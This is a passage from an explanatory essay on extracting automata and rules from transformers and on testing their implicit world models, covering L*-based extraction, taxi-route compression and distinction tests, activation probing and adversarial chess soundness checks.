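When a transformer has learned its language perfectly, we can't tell from perfect agreement whether the extracted automaton describes the transformer or just the task. The failures are more informative but hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues regard agreement of around 70 per cent as much better than chance, which they put at 50 per cent. But if a transformer accepted 70 per cent of the strings, an automaton that accepted every string would also agree with it 70 per cent of the time.

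On parity, the automaton matched the transformer almost perfectly, while the recurrent network matched the transformer only half the time. The automaton must therefore have disagreed with the recurrent network on about half the strings, which is strange because L* had learned the automaton from that network. Perhaps the transformer gave nearly every string the same label, and L* stopped at an automaton that did the same.

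Zhang and colleagues warn against taking the automaton's transitions literally. The transformer processes all the symbols together, so its representation doesn't really move from one state to the next, and they call the transitions "more of a 'simulation'". An automaton of this kind may predict the transformer's answers, but its transitions don't correspond to steps in the transformer's computation.

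Zhang and colleagues' automata for Tomita 3 and for divisibility by 3 had around 30 states, although five and three are enough. They take this as a sign that transformers memorise strings instead of learning the pattern. This is weak evidence, because Weiss and colleagues also got very large automata from recurrent networks that had failed to learn their languages, and the automaton for divisibility by 3 disagrees with its transformer on 30 per cent of strings. The result also depends on the network in the middle. On Tomita 5, replacing the simple recurrent network with a GRU lowered the automaton's agreement with the transformer from 75.7 to 68.1 per cent.

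### Automata without the second network

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that such an automaton reflects the recurrent network's internal states, not the transformer's. They also consider the recurrent network unnecessary, because a transformer that recognises a regular language must somehow determine which state a string leads to, even if it does so from the whole string at once. They therefore apply Weiss and colleagues' partition to the transformer's last activations, which a single linear step converts into the answer.

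One study extracted Moore machines, which are automata whose states can have any label, not just "accept" or "reject". The transformers had one layer, with only 16 numbers at each position. The researchers trained three on each of seven languages, using strings of 32 symbols, and tested them on strings of 100. For 19 of the 21 transformers, the method returned exactly the right machine in 0.3 seconds or less. The other two extractions reached the 30-second time limit.

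Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method finds the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language, but it can also do so when the transformer hasn't. Two of the three extractions from parity transformers gave the correct machine, although the transformers were right only 46 per cent of the time over the last ten positions of the long strings. On average, the parity machines agreed with their transformers on half of the predictions at those positions. Like Rule B in the clinic example, the correct machine describes the task rather than the network. The search for counterexamples begins with short strings, where these transformers made few mistakes.

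Another of their experiments had the opposite result. They trained transformers only on strings that belong to the language, much as language models are trained mostly on acceptable text. If the language contains only strings of 1s, a transformer trained this way never encounters a 0, so it never learns that a single 0 rules out a string, whatever follows. The extracted machines matched the transformers perfectly, even though the transformers were wrong about every prediction tested at the end of the long strings. The machines lacked the dead-end state that a string should enter once it can no longer belong to the language, which showed what the transformers had failed to learn.

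Both studies used small artificial languages, most with only two symbols, and da Silva and Yovine's 2026 bracket transformer also had a tiny alphabet.

### Checking for states without extracting them

An automaton for a more realistic task can be too large to extract or read, even if the task is easy to describe. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gives a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "south-west". The correct automaton must track both the current intersection and the destination, which takes about 21 million states for 4,580 intersections. The researchers already knew this automaton, so they compared samples of the transformers' behaviour with it.

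They used the definition of a state that L* is based on, under which two prefixes lead to the same state if they have the same valid continuations. Their compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination and checks whether the transformer allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two prefixes that lead to different states and checks whether the transformer allows the continuations that are valid after only one of them. A continuation counts as allowed if the transformer gives each of its steps a probability above 1 per cent.

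Checking only the next step would miss most errors. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Suppose one column contains 10 discs on one board and 500 on another, and the other columns are empty. Someone who plays only in that column would need 501 moves to tell the boards apart.

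They trained separate transformers on shortest routes, on shortest routes after random changes to the lengths of streets, and on random walks:

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with random changes | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

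Precision is the share of the transformer's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that it makes. A perfect model would score 1 throughout. (The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no transformer was perfect.)

Of the routes produced by the transformer trained on shortest routes, 97 per cent were the shortest possible. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of its turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent, and with 10 per cent replaced it fell to 8 per cent. They also reconstructed a map from the routes of the transformer trained on random walks, and it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the transformer's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional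 random errors don't explain the flaws in the transformer's map.

### What the taxi scores mean

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a new transformer on the shortest routes. It scored 0.11 for compression, and 0.36 and 0.21 for distinction, almost the same as the original. Their best training method, which also had the transformer predict further ahead, raised the compression score only to 0.14.

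Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one, and compression reached 0.65. It rose to 0.71 when they also trained the transformer to predict its own next internal state, to encourage compression. More training may have helped, but even the best of these transformers fell well short of a perfect score.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the original transformer trained on random walks and found a much better map than its routes imply. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from its activations whether the taxi was there with at least 90 per cent accuracy. To test whether the transformer used this information, they edited its activations as if the taxi had moved to another intersection. Its next turn was right for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 cases, compared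 with 8 per cent when they used a random intersection instead. The evidence about streets is weaker. When they activated the representation of an intersection and supplied a turn, the representation of the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 77 per cent of streets.

They attribute the illegal turns to superposition. The transformer represents thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in its activation space, so a weak signal for the true position can activate the wrong intersection. This happens mainly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the rides used to test the map.

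A transformer can get a low compression score even when its activations show the correct position. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that reached the same intersection. The activations showed the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, as the continuations led into unfamiliar situations. Moving the destination further away, without changing the routes, lowered compression from 0.98 to 0.17. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the transformer's overall score from 0.52 to 0.69, so losing track of position explains some of the shortfall but perhaps not all of it.

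An automaton that reproduced this transformer's behaviour would have to include the illegal turns, so a reader could easily conclude that the transformer had learned a false map. A description of its internal map would omit those turns and fail to predict its mistakes. Queries can show that the transformer's outputs are inconsistent, but not whether its map is wrong or it tracks its position incorrectly on a correct map.

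The original conclusion is better supported for the transformers trained on shortest routes. By Beckmann and colleagues' measure, only 13 per cent of intersections could be read reliably from one model's activations and 17 per cent from the other's. Vafa and colleagues used a different probe that found the right intersection more than 90 per cent of the time on average, so the result depends partly on the choice of probe.

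Beckmann and colleagues also found that intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations. If the transformer confuses two of them, its next turn is still legal, which helps explain why next-step accuracy can hide the problem. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues had reported a related tendency in models of Othello and of movement on a lattice, which relied on which next moves were legal when they had to extrapolate from a little new data.

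### Searching for illegal moves

The compression and distinction tests depend on the cut-off of 1 per cent. If the transformer gives a turn a probability of 1.1 per cent after one route and 0.9 per cent after another, the test counts a difference, although the two probabilities are almost equal. A low probability can also mean that a turn is legal but leads in the wrong direction, because a transformer trained on shortest routes should give such turns almost no probability.

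Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the cut-off by looking only at the model's top-ranked move. They call a model sound if this move is legal after every legal sequence. They trained 24 transformers on chess games and had a program play only legal moves against each one. The most effective version of the program picked the move after which the transformer gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Unlike Vafa and colleagues' tests, this approach also works when no finite automaton can describe the task.

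None of the 24 transformers was sound. The results for one trained on ten million random games show how much the choice of queries matters:

| How the program chose its moves | Games with an illegal reply |
|---|---|
| The transformer's own favourite legal move | 17% |
| A random legal move | 67% |
| The move most likely to cause an illegal reply | 97% |

All three figures describe the same transformer. Extracted rules that matched its behavior on games of the first kind could miss most of the situations in which it makes illegal moves. But soundness is a limited goal, because a model that produced only one legal move in each position would meet it.

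Balogh and Jelasity also tried to read the position of the pieces from the transformers' activations, and found that in most of the models this information had no causal effect on the next move. The taxi transformer's use of its internal map may therefore not be typical. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) looks for states inside a transformer that writes out intermediate steps. Its compression measure takes two prompts that lead to the same state and divides the number of neurons active on both by the number active on at least one. If those numbers are 80 and 100, compression is 0.8. Like the other internal tests, this needs more access than querying allows.

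### When the input is ordinary text

Taxi directions and chess moves come from small, fixed alphabets. To extract rules from a language model's answers to ordinary text, one must first choose what the rules can refer to. N-gram rules refer only to the last few tokens. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, and a rule about the last two tokens misses anything that depends on earlier text.

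Extracting trees and rule lists is more practical for a defined task. Suppose a company uses a language model to decide whether customers should get refunds. A researcher could write a prompt template with ten yes/no facts, such as whether the product arrived late, and ask for a one-word answer. The prompt has only 1,024 versions, so the researcher could run them all, fit a tree to the answers and measure the tree's fidelity exactly, though the score would apply only to that template. Adriaensen and Maene cite related work by Blum, Koudijs, Ozaki and Touileb (2024), who used queries to learn Horn rules from language models. In a Horn rule, several conditions together imply one conclusion.

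Real customers write letters, which can state the same facts in many different words. The researcher could send the model several wordings of each case. If the model gave its more common answer to 90 per cent of the wordings in every case, no tree that tested only those facts could exceed 90 per cent fidelity on these prompts, however large it was. A better learning algorithm wouldn't help, because the limit would come from the list of features.

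Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave language models a puzzle about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves only one possible arrangement, and so does "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3". A model should therefore judge any further statement the same way after either description. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for recall on the distinction test. The best compression score among the eight models was 0.53. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may do better. Rules based only on which arrangements remained possible could not have reproduced all the tested models' answers, because the models often gave different verdicts when the same arrangements remained.

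AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, so their records are even more varied. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026) combines automata learning with an abstraction guided by a language model to describe agents' strategies. The abstraction provides the small alphabet that automata learning needs, but the automaton can be only as detailed as that alphabet. If the abstraction gives the same symbol to deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer's data, the automaton can't distinguish them, and a fidelity score measured on the abstracted records wouldn't reflect the lost distinction.
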